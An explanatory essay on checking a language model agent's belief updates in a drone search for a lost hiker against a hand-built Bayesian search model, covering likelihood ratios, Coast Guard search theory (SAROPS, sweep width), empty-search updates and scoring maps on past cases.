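# Checking a language model's belief updates against a Bayesian search model

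## What is checked, and against what

Planners searching for a missing person or a sunken ship often keep a map showing the probability that the target is in each area. They revise these probabilities as clues turn up and as searches come back empty. This method is called Bayesian search theory, and analysts have used it to look for submarines and crashed airliners. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do part of this work by interpreting clues and directing drones. People can compare a language model's probabilities with those on a map built by hand to check whether the model's probabilities moved as far as they should have.

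In an invented example, a language model directs a few drones searching for a hiker who has not returned from a day's walk. They start where he was last seen, and one photographs a red hat on the shore of a lake. The hiker owned a red hat. The model's new estimate is that he is almost certainly by the lake, and it redirects the drones there. He may well be there, but it is unclear whether one hat justified so large a change in the estimate, or whether anyone could judge that before he is found.

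Similar designs already exist. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone system called CAIRN. In the paper's running example, the missing person is a small girl with a red hat. A drone finds a red hat floating in a lake, and the language model recommends, with "High" confidence, moving the search to the lake and its shoreline. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026), a language model reads written clues and ranks the 784 cells of a simulated wilderness for ten drones. In each search cycle, it lists its fifty highest-ranked cells, and every other cell gets a priority of zero.

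The language model is an agent because it gathers evidence and acts on it over several steps. The checking model consists of the hand-built probability map and the rules for revising it.

### What an agent's belief is

"Belief" here means the probabilities an agent states or acts on, and doesn't imply an inner life. Philosophers have defended similarly minimal accounts of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's view, on which believing something means being inclined towards actions that would generally get you what you want, provided that this belief and the rest of your beliefs were true. On this account, which doesn't require conscious experience, an agent believes the hiker is by the lake if its orders to the drones would serve the search well assuming he is there.

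Whether this way of talking is useful for language models is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it with cases from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and social-science experiments. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict one kind of answer from the other using a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is what belief really is.

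Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of confidence at all, and warn that the usual measurements may fail to track them even if they exist. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know what a language model really thinks, but less so for a search manager, who has to deal with the drones' orders whatever produced them. A practical problem remains, though. Suppose an agent states a probability of 50% for the forest and 30% for the lake, the two are equally easy to search, and it sends every drone to the lake. Its stated probabilities and its orders imply different beliefs, and whoever runs the check has to decide which to test.

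### Bayes' rule

The probability an agent holds before a piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability it holds afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The likelihood, P(E given H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

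The same rule is easier to use in odds, where the odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of H after E = likelihood ratio × odds of H before E

The likelihood ratio is P(E given H) divided by P(E given not-H). It measures how strongly the evidence favours H.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) has an example with real counts. The hypothesis is that a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000 died during the year. Of 275 million people, 2.4 million did, so the prior is 0.87%, or odds of about 1 to 114. The evidence is that the person was at least 75 years old, which was true of 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who lived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2%. The ordinary form gives the same answer: 0.57 × 0.00873 ÷ 0.0604 ≈ 0.082.

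Evidence can be ten times as probable under a hypothesis as under its denial and still leave the hypothesis improbable. An agent could easily overlook this when it updates on the red hat. If it raises its probability that the hiker is at the lake from 25% to 95%, its odds go from 1 to 3 up to 19 to 1, a factor of 57. In effect, it has treated the hat evidence as 57 times as probable if the hiker is at the lake as if the hiker is elsewhere. People who know about hikers, hats and lakes can dispute that claim.

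People who disagree about where the hiker was likely to be at the start can often still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The rules of probability do not by themselves settle what the priors should be, which the encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the problem of the priors. An agent and a checking model that start with very different priors may therefore end far apart even if both update correctly. Judging an update requires looking at the starting beliefs as well as the final ones.

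The forum essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives two relevant preconditions for the multiplication. The agent must understand each hypothesis well enough to work out what evidence to expect if it were true, and the pieces of evidence must be independent of one another given the hypothesis. In the essay's example, a sick patient who gets one false negative on a medical test will probably get another from the same kind of test, so the second result adds little. Similarly, if a second drone photographs the same hat, an agent that multiplies its odds again counts the same evidence twice.

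### Coherent, calibrated, right

There are several ways for probabilities to be good, and an agent can manage any one of them without the others.

Coherence is agreement of the stated probabilities with the rules of probability and with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of incoherence in which someone puts 0.75 on a proposition and 0.30 on its negation. If that person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 when the proposition is true, and $30 for the opposite bet, the two together cost $105 and return $100 whatever happens. Coherence is a weak requirement. An agent that gives 97% to the lake and 1% to each of three other areas is coherent. If it does the same whenever a hat turns up near water, and half of those people turn out to be elsewhere, it is not calibrated. If this hiker is in the forest, it is also wrong about this case.

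A forecaster is calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that a weather forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain every day will be calibrated but not very useful. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. If 30% of missing people are found near water, an agent that always answers 30% when asked whether a person is near water is calibrated. Asked the same question in different words in a second conversation, the agent might study each case and answer 60% for some people and 10% for the rest, and those answers could match the frequencies too. Both sets of answers would be calibrated, but in every search the agent would hold two different probabilities for the same proposition. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good forecast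 in a particular case, since a person to whom the agent gave 30% and 10% may still be found near water.

An agent can be right in a single case by luck. An agent that gives the lake 99% and, when asked separately, gives the forest 20% is incoherent, and if it jumps like this every time a hat is found, it will also be badly calibrated. It is still right this time, because the hiker is by the lake. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) makes the same point about experiments. A language model that puts all its probability on one hypothesis after a single result can beat an ideal reasoner on one run, but it loses over many runs because it sometimes rules out the true hypothesis.

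Coherence and accuracy are related. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, contrast coherence with correspondence, the fit between a judgment and the truth. Estimates that match the true probabilities perfectly must also be consistent with one another. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked 268 poker novices, amateurs and experts how often various three-card combinations come up, and measured coherence and accuracy on different sets of questions. In all three groups, more coherent people were on average more accurate. Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no such link, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the link was there but too weak to detect. Coherence is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for checking judgments against the truth.

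An agent also cannot vouch for its own calibration. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid meant this odd result as a problem for the theory of coherence, but it is also a fairly good reason to check an agent's calibration from outside.

### Three doubts about a hat

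Evidence can be ambiguous about one or more of three things. The first is what the drone saw, which might be a hat or a red plastic bag. The second is whether the object has anything to do with the missing person, since other walkers lose hats too. The third is what the object implies about where he is now. Even if the hat is his, he may have dropped it in the morning and walked on for hours, or the wind may have carried it.

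A language model can fail to resolve the second doubt consistently even when the picture is clear. Cleland-Huang and colleagues showed a model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one. The model called the bicycle relevant in one query and irrelevant in another.

CAIRN scores the doubts about a clue separately. The vision software gives a confidence about what the object is, and the language model rates the clue's relevance to the person and its significance for the search as High (0.8), Medium (0.4) or Low (0.1). A weighted average of these scores then sets how much the clue raises the probability of a search strategy, such as following waterways. Scoring the doubts separately is sensible, but averaging the scores is harder to defend because high scores on the other two can make up for low relevance. For example, if relevance has half the weight,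 a hat that the drone saw clearly (0.8) and that would mean a great deal if it were the girl's (0.8), but is probably somebody else's (0.1), scores 0.45. That is higher than the 0.4 given to a clue rated Medium on every count.

Under Bayes' rule, resolving one doubt about a clue does not make up for another. If the hat belongs to a stranger, it was about as likely to be lying on that shore wherever the hiker went, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change, however clear the photograph is. The more likely the hat is to be a stranger's, the closer the ratio for the whole clue comes to 1.

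### The four parts of a check

A check has four parts: the evidence, the agent's update on it, the checking model's update on the same evidence, and a gate. The gate is the rule for deciding, from a comparison of the two updates, whether to accept the agent's step, ask a person, or reject the step.

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar working system for search drones. A language model proposes an area to search after a clue, a separate probability model scores the proposal, and a gate accepts it, alerts a human operator or rejects it. That system checks a proposed action, whereas the check here concerns the change in probabilities that comes before the action. An agent can update far too much and still propose the right area, and the error may cause harm only later, when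 the agent keeps searching the lake after it should have moved on.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues argue that asking the agent to review its own reasoning is not enough, because the review runs through the same process that produced the decision and can inherit its blind spots. The argument is persuasive, but the same concern applies to the first part of the check. Their probability model uses a clue only if the language model has rated it at least moderately relevant. If the language model mistakes a stranger's hat for the missing person's, the probability model receives the same mistake as evidence, and the two may then agree because they share the error.

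The prior needs similar care. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally break Bayes' rule unless they can reason at length and run code. They gave the language model and their reference calculation the same prior and the same experimental results, so any gap between the posteriors had to come from the updating. In their tests with artificial proteins, they also wrote the rules that generated the evidence, so the reference answer was correct by construction. In a real search for a lost hiker, the checking model rests on estimates, so a gap between its posterior and the agent's shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

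### Why search is a good place to try it

A search suits this check because its hypotheses are places. A planner can divide the map into areas that do not overlap, add an entry for "somewhere else", and be sure that exactly one entry is true. The planner can also picture a hiker at a lake, and so can ask how probable the evidence would be if the hiker were there. Many other questions cannot be checked this way, because nobody can list the hypotheses or work out what each one predicts. *Bayesian updating in real life* gives the example of a murder, where there is no sensible way to ask how probable the evidence is if a given suspect did it until someone has a plausible account of how it could have happened.

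An empty search is also evidence, and anyone can compute its weight. Suppose a sweep of the lake shore would find the hiker four times in five if he were there. An empty sweep then has a probability of one in five if he is there and 1 if he is not, so it cuts the odds that he is there to a fifth of their previous value. The four-in-five figure can come from trials with volunteers or dummies in similar terrain. The weight of the hat is less certain, because someone has to estimate how often hats lie on lake shores. A search therefore mixes evidence whose weight can nearly be measured with evidence whose weight is a matter of judgment, and an agent has little excuse for handling the first kind badly.

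Sometimes the searchers find the object and learn where it was, but a single find can't show whether the evidence justified the agent's 95%, since a reckless guess is sometimes correct. It takes many finds to tell a reckless agent from a careful one.

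## Building the model from search theory

The probability map for the lost hiker is a small, hand-made version of a tool that navies and coast guards have used for decades. The theory behind it dates from the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group studied how to hunt for submarines. They had worked out many of its basic concepts by the spring of 1942, according to Richardson's *Search Theory*. Lawrence Stone's *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975) later set out the general mathematics of dividing a limited search effort across a probability map. The US Coast Guard plans its searches at sea with a program based on that mathematics, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS).

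To build such a model, a planner starts with scenarios of what may have happened and turns them into a map of where the missing person is likely to be. The planner then estimates how well each search would work, and revises the map as searches fail, clues turn up and the person moves. Some of the numbers are measured and others are set by judgment. If an agent uses a different number where the planner relied on judgment, it may just have judged differently.

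### From stories to a map

Early information about a missing boat is often inconsistent. Kratzke, Stone and Frost explain in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* that Coast Guard planners sort it into scenarios, each a consistent set of facts describing what may have happened. Each scenario has its own map and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The planner multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results.

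For the hiker, three stories might do:

| Scenario | Weight | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt or delayed on his planned route | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lost his way | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Left the route to visit the lake | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Combined map | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The trail's 0.40, for example, is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10. Each number in the bottom row is a probability of area, the probability that the hiker is in that area (the Coast Guard calls it the probability of containment). The four numbers add up to 1, so this model gives no probability to his being anywhere else. A more careful model would give some probability to a reserve hypothesis, in case its other assumptions are wrong.

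The weights are pure judgment, and in SAROPS the user types them in. The map for each scenario can draw on data, though usually from other cases. In *Multi-UAV Search and Rescue in Wilderness Using Smart Agent-Based Probability Models*, Ge, Jiang and Coombes (2024) cite an analysis of more than 50,000 search and rescue incidents that covers where people were found and how far they had strayed. The simplest way to use such records is to draw rings around the place where the missing person was last seen, at the distances within which 25%, 50% and 75% of cases fall. Rings ignore cliffs and rivers, so Ge and colleagues simulate the walk instead. Their simulated person starts at the last known position and repeatedly chooses among six behaviours, such as following a path, climbing for a better view, turning back or staying put. The slope of the ground sets the walking speed. Many such walks are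 combined to make a map. Ge and colleagues tested their method only on simulated searches, which can't show whether real lost people walk like the simulated ones. Someone also still has to choose how often the simulated person picks each behaviour.

The starting maps for searches at sea have simpler shapes. Richardson, Stone and colleagues (2003), in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering*, describe the options in CASP, the Coast Guard's first computerised planning system, which they built in the early 1970s. If a boat had reported its position, the planner used a bell-shaped distribution around that point. If a fisherman was lost on a known fishing ground, the planner spread the probability evenly over the ground. If there was a float plan or flight plan, the planner spread the probability along the intended track. The planner could combine all three as different scenarios.

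CASP and its successor SAROPS store the probability map as a large number of particles. Each particle is a possible path of the missing object through space and time, with a weight attached. SAROPS users choose 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles for each scenario, and a scenario the user thinks is more likely gets heavier particles rather than more of them. The probability of an area at a given time is the total weight of the particles in it at that time. For the hiker, we could scatter 10,000 equally weighted particles over the map and put 4,000 of them on the trail to give it a probability of 40%. The hiker example doesn't need particles because it has only four areas and he doesn't move, but they make it easy to model a boat that drifts for days, where no formula describes the probability map.

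The U.S. Coast Guard has used SAROPS since January 2007. As of May 2025, according to its *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025), planners could use only version 2.5 in real searches, and the Coast Guard expected the web-based version 3.0 to be fully operational between July and September of that year. In *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024), the Coast Guard said it was replacing version 2.5 because the underlying mapping software was obsolete, and promised that the new version would have a simpler interface and run faster.

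### How thorough a sweep is

The probability of detection is the probability that a search of an area finds the object if the object is there. It doesn't depend on how likely the hiker is to be in the area, so it can be high even where he almost certainly isn't.

Koopman's formula for the probability of detection needs three quantities. The track length L is the total distance the searchers travel inside the search area, the area A is the size of that area, and the sweep width W measures how well they can see. A camera that spots everything within 25 metres on either side of its track and nothing beyond has a sweep width of 50 metres. Real cameras miss some nearby objects and spot some distant ones, so the U.S. Coast Guard's *Evaluating Search Effectiveness* defines sweep width as the width of a strip, centred on the track, for which the number of objects missed inside equals the number detected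 outside. By this definition, a camera that spots half of all objects within 50 metres on either side and none beyond also has a sweep width of 50 metres.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a primer based mostly on Koopman's work, derives the formula from three assumptions:

- The object stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area.
- The searcher's path is random, in the sense that its different parts lie independently of one another.
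- Along each short stretch, the searcher always detects the object within half a sweep width on either side and never beyond.

Now cut the path into n equal pieces. Each piece has length L ÷ n and sweeps a strip of area W × L ÷ n. The object is equally likely to be anywhere in A, so the chance that it lies in this strip is the strip's share of the area:

chance that one piece finds the object = W × L ÷ (n × A)

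One minus this is the chance that the piece misses it. Because the pieces lie independently, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of n equal factors:

chance that every piece misses = (1 − W × L ÷ (n × A))ⁿ

As n grows, this expression approaches exp(−W × L ÷ A), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of detection is one minus the chance of missing everywhere:

probability of detection = 1 − exp(−W × L ÷ A)

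The coverage, W × L ÷ A, is the area the searchers would sweep if their strips never overlapped, divided by the area they have to search. At a coverage of 1, they have flown far enough to sweep the whole area once, but some strips overlap and leave gaps elsewhere, so the probability of detection is only 63%. Doubling the distance flown raises it to 86%.

In the hiker case, the trail sweep has a probability of detection of 0.8, which requires a coverage of about 1.61. Suppose the trail is ten kilometres long and the drones search 100 metres on each side, so the search area is two square kilometres. With a sweep width of 50 metres, the drones have to fly about 64 kilometres in total. If that path is cut into 100 pieces of about 640 metres, each much longer than the camera's range, the chance of missing the hiker is 0.197, already close to the formula's 0.200.

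Drones don't search at random, but the Coast Guard's primer treats the random-search formula as a floor for organised searching. At a coverage of 1, the formula gives a lower chance of detection than two models of parallel tracks. Evenly spaced tracks with a perfect camera would find every object, and Koopman's inverse-cube model, which represents the eyesight of an observer in an aircraft, gives 79%. The primer lists reasons why real searches fall towards the floor, including navigation errors, changes in the weather and unpredictable movement by the missing person. A search pattern laid out for a stationary object can do even worse if the object drifts.

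The choice of formula can change the update considerably. At the coverage of the trail sweep, the inverse-cube model gives a probability of detection of about 0.96. If the drones found nothing, the trail would keep only 3% of the probability, compared with almost 12% if the probability of detection were 0.8. An agent and a checking model could disagree by that much just because they make different assumptions about how neatly the drones flew.

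The drones log track length, and area can be measured on a map. Sweep width can be measured too. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* covers land trials with an adult and with a glove, which stands for a clue. But each sweep width applies only to a particular kind of object, sensor and set of conditions, and the Coast Guard calls the traditional way of measuring them exceptionally resource-intensive. It also says there is no adequate method for evaluating AI detection software for search planning. The drones searching for the hiker would probably use such software, so unless someone has tested it over similar ground, a planner who writes down 0.8 is still partly guessing.

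### Deciding where to look

The probability of success is the probability of area times the probability of detection. For the trail, it is 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. A sweep of the shore with the same probability of detection would have a probability of success of 0.20, so the planner searches the trail first. Even with a probability of detection of 0.95, a search of the ridge would succeed less than one time in ten. For a search of several areas, the planner adds the products to get the overall probability of success.

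Stone's theory concerns how to maximize the probability of success with a fixed amount of effort. Each extra pass over an area adds less to that probability, so the best plan eventually spreads effort across areas. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) works through a case with two areas and the exponential formula above. If the object has a 0.8 probability of being in one area and 0.2 of being in the other, the best plan puts all its effort into the likelier area until coverage there reaches 1.39. At that point, the chance that the object is there and the searchers have missed it has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. This equals the chance for the other area, so the plan divides any further effort evenly between them.

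A calculated probability of success is only as reliable as the map used to calculate it. Hong distinguishes the subjective probability of detection, which averages over the map, from the true probability, which depends on where the object actually is. If the hiker is in the forest, the trail sweep has no chance of finding him, even though the planner calculated 0.32. Hong shows that a plan can have the highest subjective probability at every moment and still have a lower true probability at every moment than some other plan. Similarly, when scenarios are merged into one map, as in the table above, a plan built on that map can have a lower true probability of detection than a plan that combines the best plans for the separate maps.

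These results mean that a high calculated probability of success is not evidence that the map is good. But someone who accepts the weights and the maps should still accept the combined probabilities, and nobody can choose a plan by its true chance of detection without already knowing where the hiker is.

### When a search comes back empty

The drones sweep the trail and find nothing. The likelihood of this result is 0.2 if he is on the trail and 1 if he is in any other area, assuming the drones don't mistake something else for him. Multiplying each probability of area by its likelihood gives 0.08 for the trail, 0.25 for the shore, 0.25 for the forest and 0.10 for the ridge.

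These numbers add up to 0.68, which is the overall probability that the sweep would come back empty. Dividing each of them by 0.68 makes them add up to 1 again and gives the posterior:

- Trail: 0.118
- Shore: 0.368
- Forest: 0.368
- Ridge: 0.147

The shore's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.368, although nobody has looked there. If an agent lowers the trail's probability and leaves those of the other areas unchanged, its update is incomplete and its probabilities no longer add up to 1.

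The U.S. Coast Guard's primer doesn't divide by the total probability left after a search. In its example, an area has a 60% chance of containing the object, and a search there has a 75% chance of detecting it if it is present. The primer puts the area at 15% afterwards. If the rest of the map started with 40%, the posterior is 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%. The undivided numbers are useful to planners because their total is one minus the probability that all the searching so far would have found the object. For the hiker, the total is 0.68, so the search had a 0.32 chance of success. If the chance of success for all the searching so far gets close to 1 and the searchers still haven't found the object, the primer advises them to consider whether they are looking in the wrong place.

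To check an agent, though, the planner has to do the division. The agent knows that the drones haven't found the hiker, so its stated probabilities should already take that into account. If its correct answer of 0.368 for the shore were compared with the undivided 0.25, the agent would seem to have raised the shore's probability for no reason.

An empty sweep also changes the weights of the scenarios. The scenario in which the hiker is hurt or delayed on his route put most of its probability on the trail, so its weight drops from 0.5 to 0.32. The weight of the scenario in which he lost his way rises from 0.3 to 0.41. SAROPS updates weights particle by particle. For each straight leg of a search, it calculates how close the aircraft or boat came to the particle and looks up the chance of a detection at that distance. It multiplies the chances of a miss over all legs and all searchers, then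 multiplies the particle's weight by the result. Particles in well-searched water lose weight, and the rest gain it when the program rescales the total to 1.

The weak point of this procedure is that it multiplies the probabilities of missing, which is correct if each pass has an independent chance of finding the object. In the primer's example, one search has a probability of detection of 0.6 and another has 0.7. The chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so their combined probability of detection is 0.88. By the same reasoning, a second empty sweep of the trail would lower the probability that the hiker is there to 0.026.

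But suppose that, if he is on the trail, he is equally likely to be in the open or under trees. The drones are certain to see him in the open and have a 0.6 chance of seeing him under trees. The average is still 0.8, so the first empty sweep again lowers the probability that he is on the trail to 0.118. But that sweep also rules out the open part of the trail, so the second has only a 0.6 chance of finding him if he is there. If it is empty too, the probability falls to 0.051, about twice the result of using 0.8 for both sweeps. An agent that gives the second sweep less weight may therefore be more accurate than a checking model that uses 0.8 again.

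SAROPS partly remedies this by giving each particle an object type. When it isn't clear whether a sailor is floating in the water or reached a life raft, some particles represent swimmers and others represent rafts. Rafts are much easier to see, so a search that finds nothing lowers the weight of the raft particles more than that of the swimmer particles. A planner could likewise use separate types for the hiker in the open and the hiker under trees. The share of particles given to each type is usually a judgment, even when the detection probabilities for each type come from trials.

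### The hat on the shore

CASP had no procedure for updating on a positive contact, because a search at sea normally ended when someone detected the target. A related system that the US Navy used to hunt submarines needed one, because the Navy kept pursuing a submarine after detecting it. As Richardson and colleagues explain, the mathematics is the same for every kind of evidence. The analyst writes a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observation for each possible state of the target, and multiplies the map by this function.

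SAROPS, as Kratzke and colleagues describe it, treats a flare sighting as a separate scenario, and the user decides how much weight to give it. This is workable, but the user has to express the strength of the clue in a single weight. A likelihood function breaks that judgment into parts that people can argue about.

For each area, the model includes the probability of finding a red hat on the shore if the hiker were in that area. The hat may be his or a stranger's. The model puts the chance that his own hat lies on the shore at 0.25 if he is at the shore, at 0.05 if he is on the trail, since he may have visited the lake and gone back, and at 0 if he is in the forest or on the ridge. The background rate, which is the chance of seeing the same clue when it has nothing to do with the missing person, is 0.05 wherever he is.

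Adding the two gives a likelihood of 0.30 for the shore, 0.10 for the trail and 0.05 for each of the others. (Strictly, his hat and a stranger's could both be there, which would make the first figure 0.2875. The posterior for the shore would change by less than one percentage point.) The whole calculation so far looks like this:

| | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
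| Likelihood of the empty trail sweep | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the empty sweep | 0.118 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.147 |
| Likelihood of the hat | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After the hat | 0.080 | 0.746 | 0.124 | 0.050 |

The hat doubles the probability that he is at the shore, from 0.368 to 0.746. That would justify sending most of the drones there, but it still leaves one chance in four that he is somewhere else.

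Most of the numbers in this step are judgments. The 0.25 is an opinion about how often people at a lake lose or put down their hats, and no database of past searches is likely to settle it. But someone could in principle measure the background rate by flying the drone over the same shore on twenty ordinary days and counting the days on which it photographs a red hat. That rate also depends on how specific the family's description is. Many more strangers' hats would match if the family had said only that the hiker owned a hat, and very few would match if his had a club badge that was visible in the photograph.

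The background rate can also cover doubts about what the photograph shows. If the drone's software sometimes mistakes a red plastic bag for a hat, the rate should include the chance that such a bag is there, because the clue is then "something that looks like a red hat".

### How the background rate limits the clue

The background rate limits how strong the clue can be. The likelihood ratio of the shore to the forest is (0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 0.05 = 6. Even if the planner were certain that a hiker at the shore would leave his hat there, the ratio couldn't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The numerator is a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and the denominator can't be less than the background rate.

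The agent that raised its probability for the lake from 25% to 95% because of a hat multiplied its odds by 57. With a background rate of 5%, no assumption about the hiker's habits can justify that factor. The background rate would have to be below about 1.8%, so the person checking the agent needs to determine whether strangers' red hats are that rare on this shore.

Changing only the background rate, and starting each time from the map after the empty trail sweep, gives these results:

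| Background rate | Likelihood ratio, shore to forest | Shore after the hat | Forest after the hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.940 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 0.887 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.746 | 0.124 |
| 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.556 | 0.247 |

An agent that assumes the hat is the hiker's is in effect using the top row, and ends up close to 95%. On a crowded beach, where the bottom row might apply, the same hat would be very weak evidence.

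The top row also shows a fault in the checking model. With no background rate, the forest's probability drops to exactly zero, and no later evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. This happens because the model gives zero likelihood to his own hat being on the shore if he is in the forest, although he may have dropped it there earlier in the day. The error hardly matters while the background rate is 0.05, but if a drone then reads his name inside the hat, the hat can't be a stranger's and the forest's probability falls to zero. Replacing the zero likelihoods for the forest and the ridge with 0.02 would leave the forest with about 7% and the shore with 85%. A planner should be suspicious of any zero in a list of likelihoods, including the ones in this example.

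The photograph also provides some evidence against the shore, because a drone looked at part of it and saw the hat but not the hiker. If that pass had a 0.2 chance of spotting him if he was on the shore, the likelihood for the shore falls from 0.30 to 0.24, and the posterior from 0.746 to about 0.70. The worked case treats the pass as too brief to count, so an agent that arrives at 0.70 may have included evidence that the checking model left out.

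### Letting the target move

So far the model has assumed that the hiker stays in one place. If he can move, the planner needs another step before each new piece of evidence, which Richardson and colleagues call the motion update. For each area where he might have been, the planner multiplies the probability that he was there by the probability that he has since moved from there to the area in question. The sum of these products is that area's new probability. The planner then multiplies each area's new probability by the likelihood of the next observation if he is there, divides by the total, and repeats both steps for the observation after that.

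At sea, drift accounts for much of the change in the probabilities. SAROPS moves every particle with the current and wind, and adds random variation to both. This variation is correlated over time, with the correlation falling to one half after an hour, so a particle in an unusually strong current tends to stay in one for a while. Wind moves a life raft much more than a swimmer, so the program uses different settings for each type of object.

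The wind and current estimates come from an environmental data server. Other inputs still rest on judgment. For instance, a user who thinks a boat probably got into trouble near a reef can mark the reef as a hazard and choose an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10. With an intensity of 10, the accident is ten times as likely to have happened in any given hour spent in the hazard as in an hour spent elsewhere on the route.

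On land there is no current, so the motion update depends on what lost people do. Suppose that during the night after the empty trail sweep, a hiker at the shore or in the forest has a one-in-ten chance of finding his way back to the trail, and otherwise stays where he is. The trail's probability then rises from 0.118 to 0.191 by morning without any new evidence. An agent that raises this probability overnight may be correct, but a checking model that assumes the hiker stays still would mark the increase as an error.

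Movement also makes the order of events matter. For a stationary target, the planner can multiply in the empty sweep and the hat in either order and get the same posterior. If the target is moving, an empty sweep of the trail lowers the probability that he was there at the time, but with every hour that passes it is weaker evidence about whether he is there now. The worked case assumes the hiker stays still from the start of the search, as he might with a hurt leg, so the numbers in the table need no adjustment for movement.

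## Scoring the model on past cases

The starting map for the hiker gives the trail a probability of 0.40, and finding him won't show whether 0.40 was a good estimate. But a planner can make maps the same way for several hundred past searches, using only what the searchers knew at the start, and compare them with where the missing people were found.

To test whether such maps are calibrated, the planner marks the most probable areas on each one until they hold 50% of the probability. If the method is calibrated, about half of the missing people will have been inside the marked regions. Regions with 25%, 75% or 95% of the probability should likewise contain about that share of the people. If the 50% regions contain only 30% of the finds, the maps are too concentrated, and a well-calibrated agent checked against them would look too cautious. Statisticians call the share of finds inside a region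 its coverage, which is unrelated to the coverage of a sweep.

A circle that contains half of all lost hikers passes the calibration test even if it was drawn without regard to the trail, the lake or the cliffs. Planners therefore also need a score that is higher when a map puts more probability where hikers were found.

### How a confident wrong map loses

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the map gave to the area where the person was. A perfect map scores 0, and worse maps have more negative scores. Suppose that in ten searches like the hiker's, each with a hat found on the shore, seven hikers turn up at the shore and three in the forest. The table compares the checking model's map after the hat is found with a more confident map and a blank one.

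| | Checking model | Confident map | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shore | 0.746 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the forest | 0.124 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Score if he is at the shore | −0.29 | −0.02 | −1.39 |
| Score if he is in the forest | −2.09 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Average over the ten searches | −0.83 | −1.40 | −1.39 |

The confident map scores 0.27 more than the checking model when the hiker is at the shore and 2.52 less when he is in the forest, so it has to be right more than nine times in ten to have the higher average score. Here it is right seven times in ten and does slightly worse than a map that contains no information. Over a long run, a map gets the best average score when its probabilities equal the actual frequencies, so exaggerating them lowers its average.

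A map gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it gives zero probability to the place where the person was, and no number of later successes can make up for that score. The drone-scheduling agent that gave a priority of zero to every cell outside its top fifty would run this risk if anyone read its priorities as probabilities. Logarithmic scores can be compared only between maps divided into the same cells, because dividing a map into smaller cells lowers the probability of each.

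MapScore, a website for testing maps of lost people's locations, used the rank of the find location instead. If the map has N pixels, of which n have a higher probability than the find location and m have the same probability (counting the find location itself), then:

r = (n + m ÷ 2) ÷ N

R = (0.5 − r) ÷ 0.5

The score R runs from −1 to 1, and a blank map gets 0. The quantity r is the share of the map that searchers would expect to cover before reaching the person if they started with the most probable pixels, never missed anyone and moved equally fast everywhere. The formula adapts an older measure from crime mapping. MapScore counts only half of the ties because the older measure would have given a blank map a perfect score (Koester, 2018, *Determining Probabilistic Spatial Patterns of Lost Persons and their Detection Characteristics*).

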